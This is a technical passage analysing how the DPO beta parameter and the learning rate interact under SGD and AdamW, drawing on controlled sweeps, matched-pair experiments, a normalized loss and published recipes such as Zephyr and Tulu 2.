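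Kruzhilov's gradient logs for Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback allow a rough estimate of how fast the margin grows. If every parameter moved by the full learning rate in the direction that raised the batch's average margin, the margin would grow by about 0.13 per step at η = 5 × 10⁻⁷. Real growth would be slower because gradient directions differ between batches and m/√v is usually well below 1. Growth of 0.05 per step is a convenient value for examples and matches the SGD example at β = 0.1.

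Once pairs saturate, their gradients shrink. The average m covers about ten steps at ρ1 = 0.9, so it follows this change closely, but v covers about a thousand steps at ρ2 = 0.999 and still reflects the larger early gradients. The numerator of the update therefore shrinks before the denominator does, and the steps get shorter.

Suppose a parameter's gradient is 1 for the first 500 steps and 0.2 from then on. A hundred steps after the drop, the Adam step is 22% of its earlier length, just above the 20% SGD would give. Two thousand steps after the drop, it is about 65%. Adam fully offsets saturation only if the gradient holds steady for much longer than v's averaging window.

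Many DPO runs end before that. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* trained for about 58 to 875 steps per stage, depending on the dataset, and *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) capped its iterative DPO runs at 1,200 steps. In a run of 281 steps, the first squared gradient still has about 75% of the weight of the last one, so v is close to a plain average over the whole run. Kruzhilov's UltraFeedback run had nearly 23,000 steps, long enough for the early gradients to lose almost all their weight in v. RMSprop with a decay rate of 0.99 averages over only about the last hundred steps, so it should offset more of the saturation than AdamW does in a run of ordinary length.

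The simplest approximation for a short run holds v at its initial value. If ∇Δ also stays constant, a single pair follows

dΔ/dt = 2ηc · σ(−βΔ)

u + eᵘ − 1 = 2ηβc · t

This is the SGD solution with one factor of β removed. With ηc = 0.05, the scaled margin reaches 1 after about 270 steps at β = 0.1 and 2,700 steps at β = 0.01. Under SGD, the β = 0.01 run would need about 27,000 steps.

The next table gives the margin after 1,000 steps for three runs. In each column, η is set so that the first step at β = 0.1 raises the margin by 0.05. In the last column, v follows Adam's formula, but the calculation ignores the short lag in m.

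| Run | SGD | Adam with v fixed | Adam with ρ2 = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1, rate η | 22 | 22 | 28 |
| β = 0.01, rate η | 4.9 | 44 | 47 |
| β = 0.01, rate 10η | 44 | 218 | 280 |

If v followed the gradient instantly, this single pair's margin would reach 50 at either beta, and a tenfold learning rate would take it to 500. Beta matters here because v responds slowly.

At a fixed learning rate, lowering beta makes the SGD run move less over these 1,000 steps but makes the Adam run move more. Under Adam, the smaller-beta run starts at the same speed as the larger-beta run but begins to slow later, so in this model it never falls behind. The Adam result agrees with the usual reading of beta. Kruzhilov notes that Adam largely restores the expected dependence on 1/β when ε is negligible.

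Clipping can delay the slowdown in the larger-beta run. In the UltraFeedback example, the raw gradient at β = 0.1 starts at 8.9 times the clipping limit. Until it shrinks below that limit, Adam receives gradients of constant length, and saturation alone does not shorten the steps. This would make the difference between the two betas smaller than the table suggests.

Adam divides each parameter's gradient, averaged over the pairs in a batch, by a single number, so a saturated pair still counts for less than an unsaturated one. Beta therefore still affects the relative weights of pairs under AdamW. Steps can also shorten after the easy pairs saturate, because more of the gradient then comes from difficult or mislabelled pairs, which may pull in conflicting directions. Such conflicts lower m relative to √v even if v has adjusted to the smaller gradients.

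### Opposite advice about the learning rate

With SGD, cutting beta tenfold makes the first step ten times shorter, so the learning rate has to be ten times higher to restore it. With AdamW, the first step doesn't shrink when beta is cut, so raising the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ would make that step ten times as long. The lower beta already makes the preference pairs saturate later, so the model would move further even at the old learning rate.

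If good models tend to lie at a similar distance from the reference model, the best learning rate under AdamW should stay about the same or fall somewhat when beta falls. This conclusion depends heavily on that assumption. If quality depended mainly on how well the model fits the preference pairs, raising the learning rate for a smaller beta could be right, because AdamW runs with equal ηβ follow roughly the same path for the scaled margin and so have similar loss curves.

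One case in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* fits the first view. With AdamW and β = 0.05, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on one type of preference collapsed into counting sequences and endless repetition. Raising beta to 0.2 fixed this. The paper reports only one learning rate, 2 × 10⁻⁵. The change in beta would have made the early steps four times longer under unclipped SGD, but under AdamW it should have left their size unchanged and made saturation happen sooner, which could plausibly prevent a collapse. This is only one case, and a lower learning rate might also have worked.

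Training runs over a grid of beta and learning rate values can test whether the SGD rule carries over to AdamW. If it does, the best learning rate should rise as beta falls, but if the argument from distance is right, it should stay level or fall. A small grid in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* can't show which is right, because validation accuracy ranged only from 78.1% to 80.5% across its twelve settings.

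## Controlled sweeps of beta at a fixed learning rate

Kruzhilov tested fourteen betas using SGD at a fixed learning rate and found that as beta rose from a very small value, the model at first moved further from the reference model, then less far. The movement peaked near β = 0.0025, one-fortieth of the common default of 0.1, so at all the ordinary values in the sweep, raising beta kept the model closer to the reference, as is usually expected. Under AdamW, very small betas also kept the model near the reference, but only at about 10⁻⁵ and below.

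### The HelpSteer3 sweep

Every run in the main sweep trained a LoRA adapter for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on 36,299 pairs from HelpSteer3. The optimizer was SGD with batches of 24, and the learning rate warmed up to 2 × 10⁻⁴, then fell along a cosine curve. Each run took six epochs, or 9,078 updates, and lasted about three days. Kruzhilov reports 40 of these runs, with up to five random seeds per beta near the peak but only one each at β = 0.2 and β = 0.3.

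Only beta and the seed differed between runs, so the sweep isolates the effect of beta in this setup. The setup is narrow, though. One author ran all the experiments, using adapters on models of at most about 4 billion parameters. The sweep also used SGD, which few people use for DPO.

The evidence that the initial gradient is proportional to beta also comes from these runs. At the first logged step, the mean absolute gradient per parameter was 4.12 × 10⁻⁶ at β = 0.0005, 8.37 × 10⁻⁶ at β = 0.001 and 1.64 × 10⁻⁵ at β = 0.002. Dividing each by beta gives 0.00823, 0.00837 and 0.00822.

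A single run at β = 0.075 had a lower ratio, 0.00717, over steps 100 to 500. Saturation could explain the difference, because at that beta an average margin of only 3.5 would shrink the gradient by 13%.

Kruzhilov estimated the KL divergence, given here per token, from eight sampled responses to each of 256 validation prompts. The margins are averages over 1,920 validation pairs.

| β | Runs | KL per token | Mean margin |
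|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 4 | 0.042 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 4 | 0.353 | 28 |
| 0.0015 | 3 | 0.611 | 73 |
| 0.0025 | 5 | 1.00 | 152 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 0.842 | 120 |
| 0.01 | 4 | 0.540 | 75 |
| 0.04 | 2 | 0.130 | 29 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.010 | 12 |

Each row describes the epoch with the lowest validation loss. Kruzhilov computed this loss from the trained model's raw log-probabilities with beta set to 1, to make runs with different betas comparable.

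The peak is much too large to be seed noise. The average KL divergences at β = 0.0025 and β = 0.01 differ by 0.46, while their standard deviations were only 0.02 and 0.008. KL divergence rose with β up to 0.0025 and fell 54-fold between 0.01 and 0.3, so a sweep of only ordinary betas would have shown just the textbook decrease.

The ordering of the runs by KL divergence also changed during training. The β = 0.002 run overtook the β = 0.01 run only after the third epoch, and finished at 0.83 against 0.54. Someone comparing the two runs after two epochs would have concluded that the higher beta moves the model further. The SGD equation for a single pair predicts this kind of crossing.

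### A threshold for stopping

Kruzhilov explains the peak by supposing that training on a pair effectively stops when the gradient with respect to its margin falls below a tolerance τ. The tolerance stands in for several things at once, including noise between batches, the falling learning rate and the limited number of steps. Training then stops when

β · σ(−βΔ) = τ

Since σ(−βΔ) equals 1/(1 + e^(βΔ)), this rearranges to

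Δ* = (1/β) · log(β/τ − 1)

where Δ* is the margin at which the pair stops learning. At β = 2τ the logarithm is zero, and so is the margin. For any smaller beta, the initial gradient of β/2 is already below the tolerance, so the model should not move at all. Kruzhilov calls this range the dead zone.

Above 2τ, raising beta has two opposing effects. It increases the logarithm because training starts further above the tolerance, but it also decreases the factor 1/β. To find the maximum, write v = β/τ − 1 and set the derivative of Δ* to zero, which gives

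log v = 1 + 1/v

The solution is v ≈ 3.59, so Δ* peaks at about 0.28/τ when β ≈ 4.6τ. For much larger β, Δ* falls roughly as log(β/τ)/β.

The observed peak lies between β = 0.0025 and β = 0.003. Dividing the midpoint by 4.6 gives τ ≈ 6.0 × 10⁻⁴, with an uncertainty of about 9% from the spacing of the betas. Kruzhilov also fitted the shape of the curve to the mean margins at twelve betas and obtained τ ≈ 6.4 × 10⁻⁴.

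The agreement between these estimates is weak evidence for the threshold, because both come from the sweep that the threshold is supposed to explain. Kruzhilov calls the agreement a check of internal consistency. It would be a much better test to estimate τ from one sweep and use it to predict the peak of another. Kruzhilov also outlines how to estimate τ from the drift and noise of the margin within a single run, which would avoid fitting it to the peak.

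The fit also requires an adjustable vertical scale. With τ = 6.4 × 10⁻⁴, the formula gives a margin of 429 at β = 0.0025, but the observed mean was 152, so Kruzhilov multiplies the whole curve by about 0.35. Some mismatch is expected because the formula describes a single pair, while margins varied widely across the validation pairs. At that β, the median margin was 87 and the 95th percentile was 708. Setting the curve's height from the 95th percentile instead of the mean lowers the estimate of τ by about a third, to 3.9 × 10⁻⁴.

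The dead zone is the least convincing part of the model. It should extend to about β = 0.0012, but training below that value was slow and did not stop. The runs at β = 0.001 reached a KL divergence of 0.353, more than the 0.290 at β = 0.02. Even the runs at β = 0.0005 reached a higher divergence than the run at β = 0.2, which reached 0.019.

### A peak without a threshold

A limited number of steps is enough to produce a peak, even with no tolerance. Under SGD with a constant g, the length of the margin's gradient, the scaled margin u of a single pair at the end of a run satisfies

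u + eᵘ − 1 = β²g²H

where H is the sum of the learning rates over all steps. The final margin is u/β. When beta is small, the pair barely saturates and its final margin is about βg²H/2, which grows with beta. When beta is large, the margin is roughly log(β²g²H)/β, which shrinks. The maximum comes at exactly u = 2, or β = √(1 + e²)/(g√H).

For the HelpSteer3 sweep, Kruzhilov gives H ≈ 0.91 and an initial g of about 250. The next table compares the observed mean margins with the values given by the threshold formula, scaled by 0.35, and by the equation for a run of fixed length, which has no fitted quantities.

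| β | Observed | Threshold, scaled | Fixed length, no threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 16 | 0 | 14 |
| 0.001 | 28 | 0 | 28 |
| 0.0025 | 152 | 150 | 68 |
| 0.01 | 75 | 94 | 162 |
| 0.04 | 29 | 36 | 112 |
| 0.3 | 12 | 7 | 28 |

The fixed-length equation is very close at the two smallest betas, where the threshold formula predicts no movement. This suggests that those runs ended before they had gone far. But at larger betas, the equation puts the peak at about β = 0.012, more than four times the actual value, and overestimates the margins beyond it.

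Part of the error comes from treating g as constant. Kruzhilov's estimate of g rose to about 360 during the first epoch at β = 0.0025, and using that value raises the predicted margin there from 68 to 134. But a larger g makes the overestimates at high betas worse. The equation also leaves out conflicts between pairs, and it describes a training pair, whereas the observed margins come from held-out pairs.

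If batch noise sets the tolerance, τ is proportional to 1/η, so doubling the learning rate should halve the beta at the peak, and training for longer at the same rate should not change it. If the length of the run matters instead, doubling either the learning rate or the number of steps should lower the beta at the peak by a factor of about 1.4. Repeating the sweep with twice as many steps could help to separate the two explanations.

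Kruzhilov's other SGD runs don't settle the question. Kruzhilov trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human comparisons, at a peak learning rate of 10⁻³, five times the HelpSteer3 rate. After a late surge in its gradients, the β = 0.001 run reached a lower validation loss (again measured with beta set to 1) than the β = 0.01 run, the opposite of the order on HelpSteer3. Both explanations predict a lower peak beta at a higher learning rate, but the model and data changed too, and Kruzhilov attributes some of the surge to noisy preference labels.

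### AdamW at very small betas

Kruzhilov also swept beta under AdamW, using Hugging Face's trainer and UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses scored by GPT-4. Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 for six epochs at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, with five seeds at each of four betas: 10⁻⁸, 7 × 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³. At the three smallest betas the KL divergence stayed close to zero, while at β = 10⁻³ the model clearly learned. Repeating three of the four betas at double the learning rate, 10⁻⁶, gave the same result.

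The training loss also stayed near log 2 in the three small-beta settings, but this does not show that training stalled, because at β = 10⁻⁶ even a margin of 1,000 would lower the loss only from 0.6931 to 0.6926.

No UltraFeedback runs used a β between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³, so learning could resume anywhere in that thousandfold range. The constant ε in Adam's denominator only partly explains the stall. Based on the initial estimate of β_crit, the beta at which ε halves the step, steps at β = 10⁻⁶ would be about 61% of their full length, rising to about 96% by the end of training. Those reductions seem too small to keep a model near its reference for six epochs.

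A parameter whose gradient has the mean absolute size would start at 28% of its full step. This may explain some of the remaining difference, but the experiment doesn't measure how much.

On HH-RLHF, Mamba-2 2.7B showed a similar slowdown at β = 10⁻⁵ with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. Its gradients were close to zero in the first epoch, but their norm grew from 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 0.2 by the end of the run, so the slowdown was probably temporary.

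An ordinary AdamW sweep starts at around β = 0.01, a thousand times higher than even the Mamba-2 value. So if the lowest beta in such a sweep performs badly, tiny gradients are unlikely to have stalled training. A more plausible cause is that the policy moved too far from the reference model.

Another of Kruzhilov's AdamW experiments supports this, although it divided the DPO loss by β. On HelpSteer3 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the runs at β = 0.002 learned more aggressively than those at β = 0.015.

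### Independent sweeps at ordinary betas

Other researchers' sweeps are consistent with the usual interpretation of beta in the ordinary range. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained two 7-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback for three epochs, with betas from 0.1 down to 0.005. They scored the models on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's responses with GPT-4's own.

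| β | Mistral score | Mistral pairs in the right order | Tulu 2 score | Tulu 2 pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 49.5% | 9.4 | 46.2% |
| 0.02 | 16.1 | 54.4% | 10.5 | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.3 | 60.5% | 7.9 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.4 | 70.4% | degenerate | 68.0% |

A pair is in the right order if the trained model gives the preferred response the higher probability. The starting models ordered about 44% of validation pairs correctly, so the steady rise in this share as beta falls is a sign that training moves the model further from its starting point. Liu and colleagues also found that individual token probabilities changed more at smaller betas. Quality improved with this movement up to a point and then fell sharply, which fits the view that failures at low but ordinary values of beta come from moving too far.

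Liu and colleagues chose checkpoints in this sweep by validation loss, so models with different betas may have trained for different numbers of steps, which weakens the control.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of beta. The KL divergence at the end of training clearly depended on beta. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), runs at β = 0.05 and β = 0.01 also ended with higher KL divergence than runs at β = 0.5. However, the low-beta runs included an extra length penalty, so beta was not the only difference.

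A few sources describe beta the opposite way. *SP^2DPO* (2026), for example, associates smaller betas with softer updates and a model that stays closer to the reference. Kruzhilov's SGD runs below β = 0.0025 fit that description, but the sweeps at ordinary betas do not.

None of these sweeps can distinguish the SGD account from the AdamW one, because both predict less movement at higher betas once beta is above the SGD peak. The sweeps also show that the length of a run affects which beta looks best. In the Pythia experiments, the low-beta runs usually reached their highest win rates after a quarter of an epoch and then got worse as the KL divergence kept rising. Comparing the runs at the end of the epoch would therefore favor a higher beta than comparing them after a quarter of it.

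## Controlled tests of rescaling the learning rate when beta changes

Because beta multiplies the gradient, multiplying the learning rate η by k when beta is divided by k keeps the product ηβ fixed. For example, cutting beta from 0.1 to 0.02 would require raising the learning rate fivefold. Under SGD, this rescaling keeps the first steps the same length, but in Kruzhilov's experiments the rescaled runs still ended at very different distances from the reference model. Under AdamW, the first steps are already about equal without rescaling, so rescaling makes them unequal.

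### Who recommends rescaling

The rule that the learning rate should be rescaled when beta changes seems to be an inference from the gradient formula rather than established advice. Thinking Machines lists a starting beta of 0.1 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ as separate settings, and Hugging Face's guide to DPO gives no formula connecting the two. Lambert teaches that beta scales the step, which is the rule's premise, but doesn't derive advice about the learning rate from it.

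Kruzhilov comes closest to endorsing the rule. He writes that retuning the learning rate can make up for much of the difference in speed between betas, and he scales the rate as 1/β in several SGD experiments. But he considers this a workaround outside the loss and recommends changing the loss instead.

Hugging Face gives the opposite advice for a related method, Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which trains on single responses labelled good or bad. Beta multiplies the gradient of KTO's loss too. According to Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, each beta has a maximum learning rate that training can tolerate, and users who lower beta should also lower the learning rate. At β = 0.1, the maximum for most models is 10⁻⁶.

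The KTO trainer uses AdamW by default, so this advice makes sense if the main danger of a low beta is that the model drifts too far, but Hugging Face gives no data to support it. Hugging Face also strongly recommends keeping the learning rate between 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁶. Someone who starts at the ceiling of 10⁻⁶ and lowers the rate in proportion to beta will therefore leave that range once beta has fallen by more than half.

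### Matched pairs under SGD

Kruzhilov compared four pairs of settings. Within each pair, ηβ was the same and the betas differed by a factor of two or three. All the runs used SGD and LoRA adapters and lasted six epochs. Each cell of the table lists the smaller-beta run first.

| Dataset and model | Betas | Learning rates | Final validation losses | Final KL per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, Qwen3-4B | 0.01, 0.02 | 10⁻³, 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.521, 0.522 | 0.81, 0.28 |
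| HelpSteer3, Qwen3-4B | 0.05, 0.1 | 2 × 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁴ | 0.583, 0.585 | 0.085, 0.008 |
| UltraFeedback, Ministral-3B | 0.01, 0.03 | 3 × 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁴ | 0.662, 0.659 | 0.72, 0.12 |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.005, 0.015 | 3 × 10⁻³, 10⁻³ | 0.661, 0.659 | 4.06, 1.33 |

The first pair is the best evidence because it has four seeds per setting, while the others have one. From the end of the first epoch onward, its two validation losses differed by at most about 0.005. The smaller-beta model's KL divergence was 2.9 to 4.1 times that of the other model. A three-epoch repeat with one seed gave a similar ratio (3.3 to 3.9) and even closer losses.

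The two UltraFeedback models also differed a lot in quality, although their loss curves gave no reason to prefer either one. Kruzhilov scored them on AlpacaEval 2, using a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as the judge. The length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for judges' tendency to favor longer answers, was 48.6% at β = 0.01 and 62.4% at β = 0.02. On IFEval, a set of instructions that a program can check, the smaller-beta model scored about two points lower.

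The HelpSteer3 pair had a KL ratio of about 10. (One sentence in the paper gives 1.0, but the logged values do not support it.) The estimate of 10 is imprecise because the larger-beta model had barely changed. Its estimated KL divergence after one epoch was −0.0033. A true KL divergence can't be negative, so the sampling error must have been at least that large. An error of 0.003 in its final KL estimate of 0.0083 would put the ratio anywhere from about 7.5 to 16.

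Rescaling probably made the two HelpSteer3 models less alike. Every run in Kruzhilov's main sweep on the same model and dataset used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴. Interpolating between neighbouring betas in that sweep gives a KL divergence of about 0.10 at β = 0.05 and 0.046 at β = 0.1, a ratio of only about 2. The sweep used different training code and a different batch size, so the comparison isn't exact, but its interpolated value at β = 0.05 is close to the 0.085 from the matched pair's β = 0.05 run, which used the same learning rate. Most of the extra difference within the matched pair came from halving the learning rate of the larger-beta run.

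The third pair used Ministral-3B-Instruct, a community model that is not an official Mistral release. Its losses differed by at most about 0.008, while the KL ratio ranged from 6.2 to 8.0.

On HH-RLHF, the losses differed for most of the run. After one epoch they were 0.642 for the smaller beta and 0.671 for the larger one, and the training losses still differed at the end (0.62 and 0.53). The validation losses met in the final epoch, but only because the smaller-beta run had been getting worse since its second epoch. Its KL divergence rose from 2.7 to 4.1 over the same period, which looks like overfitting at a very high learning rate.

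### Why the losses can match when the models differ

The loss depends only on the scaled margin u = βΔ. A margin of 100 at β = 0.01 and a margin of 50 at β = 0.02 therefore both give a loss of 0.313, even though the first margin is twice as large.

In the constant-g² equations, runs with equal ηβ match only in the early steps. The larger-beta run has a higher u at first but saturates sooner, so the smaller-beta run can reach the same u. By then, the smaller-beta run has a much larger unscaled margin.

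The UltraFeedback runs showed this order. After half an epoch, the loss was 0.566 at β = 0.02 and 0.573 at β = 0.01, but the models had already separated, with KL divergences of 0.15 and 0.47 respectively. Half an epoch is about 1,170 steps, a long time at these learning rates. With the gradient length from Kruzhilov's AdamW log for the same model and dataset, the single-pair equation gives a scaled margin of 1 for the larger-beta run after about 430 steps at the peak rate.

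The losses then matched more closely than the equation predicts. For a single pair, if the loss is 0.52 at the larger beta, it should be about 0.60 at half that beta, but the observed losses differed by less than 0.01. Kruzhilov attributes this to both runs settling near the same scaled margin, where noise between batches outweighs the remaining gradient. That margin depends on the learning rate and beta only through their product.

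Disagreement among judges could have the same effect, because it puts the minimum of the average loss at the same finite scaled margin for every beta. Two runs that both get close to the minimum will have nearly equal losses. The UltraFeedback losses are consistent with this, since they fell only from about 0.55 to 0.52 over the last five epochs. Neither explanation accounts for HH-RLHF, where the smaller-beta run had the lower loss from the first epoch to the fifth, although the equations predict that it should have had the higher loss.

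Gradient clipping may have helped the HelpSteer3 losses match. Kruzhilov ran both experiments in Hugging Face's trainer, which clips gradients to a norm of 1.0 by default, and the initial gradients would have had norms of about 6 and 12. If the default was on, every early step would have had length η. The smaller-beta run would then have taken steps twice as long as the other run's, and the two scaled margins would have grown at the same rate from the start.

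Equal losses imply a ratio of margins but not a ratio of KL divergences. For small changes to a model, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change, so doubling the margin should multiply the KL divergence by about four, and tripling it by about nine. The ratios for the two UltraFeedback pairs were somewhat below those figures. The HH-RLHF ratio was much lower, at 1.8 to 3.1, but those models had changed too much for the approximation to be useful.

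### Ranking runs by their loss

Loss values from runs with different betas can't show which model is better or which has moved further, because a smaller beta pulls the loss towards log 2 whatever the model has learned. Lowering β from 0.02 to 0.01 raises the loss from 0.31 to 0.47 for a pair the model orders correctly with a log-ratio margin of 50, but lowers it from 1.31 to 0.97 if the model orders the pair wrongly by the same margin. The same model can therefore look better or worse at a smaller beta, depending on how many validation pairs it gets wrong.

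The problem also occurs under AdamW. Kruzhilov trained models on HelpSteer3 with β set to 0, 0.002 and 0.015, using a version of the loss that allows β = 0. The run at β = 0.015 had the best ordinary DPO loss on validation pairs, while the run at β = 0 stayed at exactly log 2 because u is always zero there. When Kruzhilov scored every run with β = 1, the order reversed, and the two runs that had learned most aggressively did best.

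Scoring all the runs with one common beta avoids this problem, but the choice of beta still matters. At β = 1, a pair ranked incorrectly by a margin of 50 adds 50 to the total loss, while a pair ranked correctly by the same margin adds almost nothing, so the worst mistakes dominate the average. Even with a common beta, the loss does not measure the quality of generated text.

### Dividing the loss by beta

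Kruzhilov's proposed remedy is to subtract log 2 from the DPO loss and divide the result by beta:

normalized loss = (1/β) · log((1 + e^(−βΔ)) / 2)

He calls this the centered-softplus loss, after a function that Srinivas and colleagues introduced in 2022 for a different purpose. Its derivative with respect to the margin is

d loss / dΔ = −σ(−βΔ)

The gradient is no longer multiplied by beta, so its size starts at one half for every pair, regardless of beta. Beta now controls only how soon the pair saturates. Subtracting a constant from the loss and dividing by a positive constant do not change which parameters minimize the average loss, so for any positive beta the minimizer is the same as in ordinary DPO.

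As beta approaches zero, the normalized loss approaches −Δ/2, whose gradient doesn't shrink as the margin grows, so nothing in the loss limits the margin. Kruzhilov found training at β = 0 less stable than at any positive beta he tried. As beta becomes very large, the loss approaches max(−Δ, 0), which penalizes misordered pairs in proportion to the error and ignores correctly ordered pairs.

Under SGD, the two losses give identical updates if

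η_norm = β · η_standard

Both runs in the UltraFeedback pair convert to η_norm = 10⁻⁵. Changing beta at a fixed learning rate under the normalized loss is therefore equivalent to applying the rescaling rule under the standard loss, and in both cases a smaller beta leads to a model further from the reference. In Kruzhilov's stopping model, the peak and the dead zone disappear, and the final margin is proportional to 1/β. This restores the textbook meaning of beta, which is an advantage, but it doesn't keep the distance from the reference model constant.

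Kruzhilov repeated the pair of UltraFeedback runs with the normalized loss and got almost the same results. The length-controlled win rates were 49.4% and 63.4%, compared with 48.6% and 62.4% for the standard loss.

He then ran a larger comparison on HelpSteer3 at β = 0.01, with eight seeds for each loss and the learning rates converted by the formula:

| Measure | Standard DPO | Normalized loss | p-value |
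|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 54.7% | 55.5% | 0.63 |
| IFEval, strict, whole prompts | 80.1% | 81.2% | 0.11 |
| IFEval, strict, single instructions | 86.2% | 87.0% | 0.08 |

None of the measures showed a statistically significant difference. Kruzhilov acknowledges that eight pairs of runs are too few to establish that the losses are equivalent in practice, and he states that the experiments are not meant to show a performance advantage over well-tuned DPO. The algebra is better evidence of equivalence than the test, since it shows that the two losses can differ only through rounding and other numerical effects.

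Gradient clipping can break the equivalence. At β = 0.01, the gradient of the normalized loss is a hundred times larger than that of the standard loss, so the clipping limit has to be a hundred times higher. Switching losses and converting the learning rate but keeping a limit of 1.0 could make the steps far shorter.

The normalized loss makes differences in movement visible. In a three-epoch version of the UltraFeedback comparison, the final normalized training losses were −17.5 at β = 0.01 and −9.0 at β = 0.02, while the standard losses would have been nearly equal. However, the model with the lower normalized loss is not necessarily better. In the longer comparison, the β = 0.01 model again had the lower normalized loss, but its win rate was 14 points worse. Kruzhilov's description of normalized losses as comparable across betas is therefore too strong if it means that they rank models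 by quality.

There is also a mathematical bias, because the same margins always give a lower normalized loss at a smaller beta (or an equal one, if every margin is zero). For example, a margin of 100 scores −38 at β = 0.01 and −28 at β = 0.02. Choosing the run with the lowest normalized loss would therefore favor small betas even if the models were identical.

### When to rescale

With SGD, rescaling the learning rate is a reasonable first guess when beta is so small that the model barely moves within the available steps. It restores the early speed, and the experimenter can then lower the learning rate if the model moves too far. Rescaling is unnecessary on the other side of the peak in the HelpSteer3 sweep, where cutting beta at a fixed learning rate already moved the model further. Rescaling there would move it further still, and the matched pairs suggest that the extra movement can be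 large.

At ordinary betas, AdamW and RMSprop already cancel the factor of beta in the gradient, so the gradient's size gives no reason to rescale the learning rate when beta changes. Raising the learning rate to compensate for a lower beta makes the early steps larger and moves the model much further, while the loss curve stays nearly the same. An experimenter could easily mistake the similar loss curves for evidence that the correction worked.

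This conclusion about AdamW comes from algebra, because all of Kruzhilov's matched pairs used SGD. A smaller beta may still work better with a higher learning rate for some other reason, but only runs that vary both settings can test this. Some rescaling could also be justified at betas small enough for Adam's ε to matter.

The conversion formula for the normalized loss has the same limitation. Under AdamW, dividing the loss by beta barely changes the steps, so the learning rate should stay the same. Converting a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ at β = 0.1 would give 5 × 10⁻⁸ and needlessly make every step ten times shorter.

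### What to log

The unscaled margin is the easiest replacement for the loss. Dividing the reward margin logged by Hugging Face's trainer by beta gives the average Δ. The logged rewards of the preferred and rejected responses are worth dividing by beta too, since they show whether the margin grew because the preferred response became more likely or because the rejected one became less likely. The trainer also logs the share of pairs with a positive margin, which can be compared directly across betas because beta doesn't affect the sign, but it doesn't measure distance.

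KL divergence measures the distance from the reference model more directly, but Hugging Face doesn't list it among the metrics for its DPO trainer. Kruzhilov's estimates required generating 2,048 responses per checkpoint. Estimates for models close to the reference require more, as the negative estimate on HelpSteer3 shows.

Neither number measures whether the movement was useful. In the UltraFeedback pair, the model with the larger KL divergence performed worse, while in the sweep by Liu and colleagues, moving further helped up to a point and then suddenly hurt. Choosing between betas therefore requires a downstream score for each run, ideally at several checkpoints, along with the KL divergence.

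## What published training recipes and method comparisons tuned

The best-known DPO recipes involved little joint tuning of beta and the learning rate. Zephyr and Tulu 2, the models that made DPO popular, were both trained with β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, and neither paper reports trying other values for DPO. The Tulu 3 paper tested several values of each setting, but changed only one setting at a time.

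| Recipe | β | Learning rate | Reported search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original DPO | 0.1 (0.5 for summarization) | 10⁻⁶ | Beta, on film reviews |
| Zephyr 7B | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Number of epochs |
| Tulu 2, 7B to 70B | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | None for DPO |
| Tulu 3 8B | 5, length-normalized | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Beta, learning rate and epochs, one at a time |
| Tulu 3 70B | 5, length-normalized | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | Learning rate |

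Rafailov and colleagues set the first defaults using RMSprop. With that optimizer, raising beta for summarization without changing the learning rate would have left the early steps about the same length but made preference pairs saturate about five times sooner. They acknowledged that they had not meaningfully tuned beta for summarization.

### Zephyr and Tulu 2

In *Zephyr* (2023), Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on about 200,000 synthetic dialogues, then ran DPO on UltraFeedback, which has four responses to each of 64,000 prompts. They used the response GPT-4 scored highest as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. They trained using AdamW with no weight decay, a batch size of 32, and a learning rate that warmed up over the first 10% of updates and then fell linearly.

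They report varying only one training setting, the number of epochs. The best model had one epoch of supervised fine-tuning and three of DPO. After the first DPO epoch, the model ordered the training pairs almost perfectly, which they took as a sign of strong overfitting, but its benchmark results kept improving. A model with one DPO epoch scored 7.00 on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10, and the final model scored 7.34.

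An epoch search partly overlaps with a learning-rate search. Under a linear schedule, the learning rates in a run add up to about half the peak rate times the number of updates. AdamW can therefore move the parameters about three times as far in three epochs as in one, and tripling the peak rate to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ for a single epoch would have the same effect on that limit. But the epoch search doesn't show whether the shorter run at the higher rate would have worked as well, or whether a different beta would have suited either run better.

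There is also some doubt about Zephyr's beta. The paper gives 0.1, but in eengad's Hugging Face discussion thread *Question*, a user reproducing the recipe with a small Gemma model linked to a released Zephyr configuration file and gave its beta as 0.01. The thread doesn't show which value was used to train the published model. Under AdamW, the pairs would take about ten times as long to saturate at β = 0.01, so the model could move further over three epochs.

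Tulu 2 is a family of Llama 2 models from the Allen Institute for AI. In *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), Ivison, Wang and colleagues took their DPO settings from Zephyr, including the batch size and the three epochs, and applied them to models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They were surprised that the settings worked at every size. DPO raised the 70-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval win rate from 86.6% to 95.1%.

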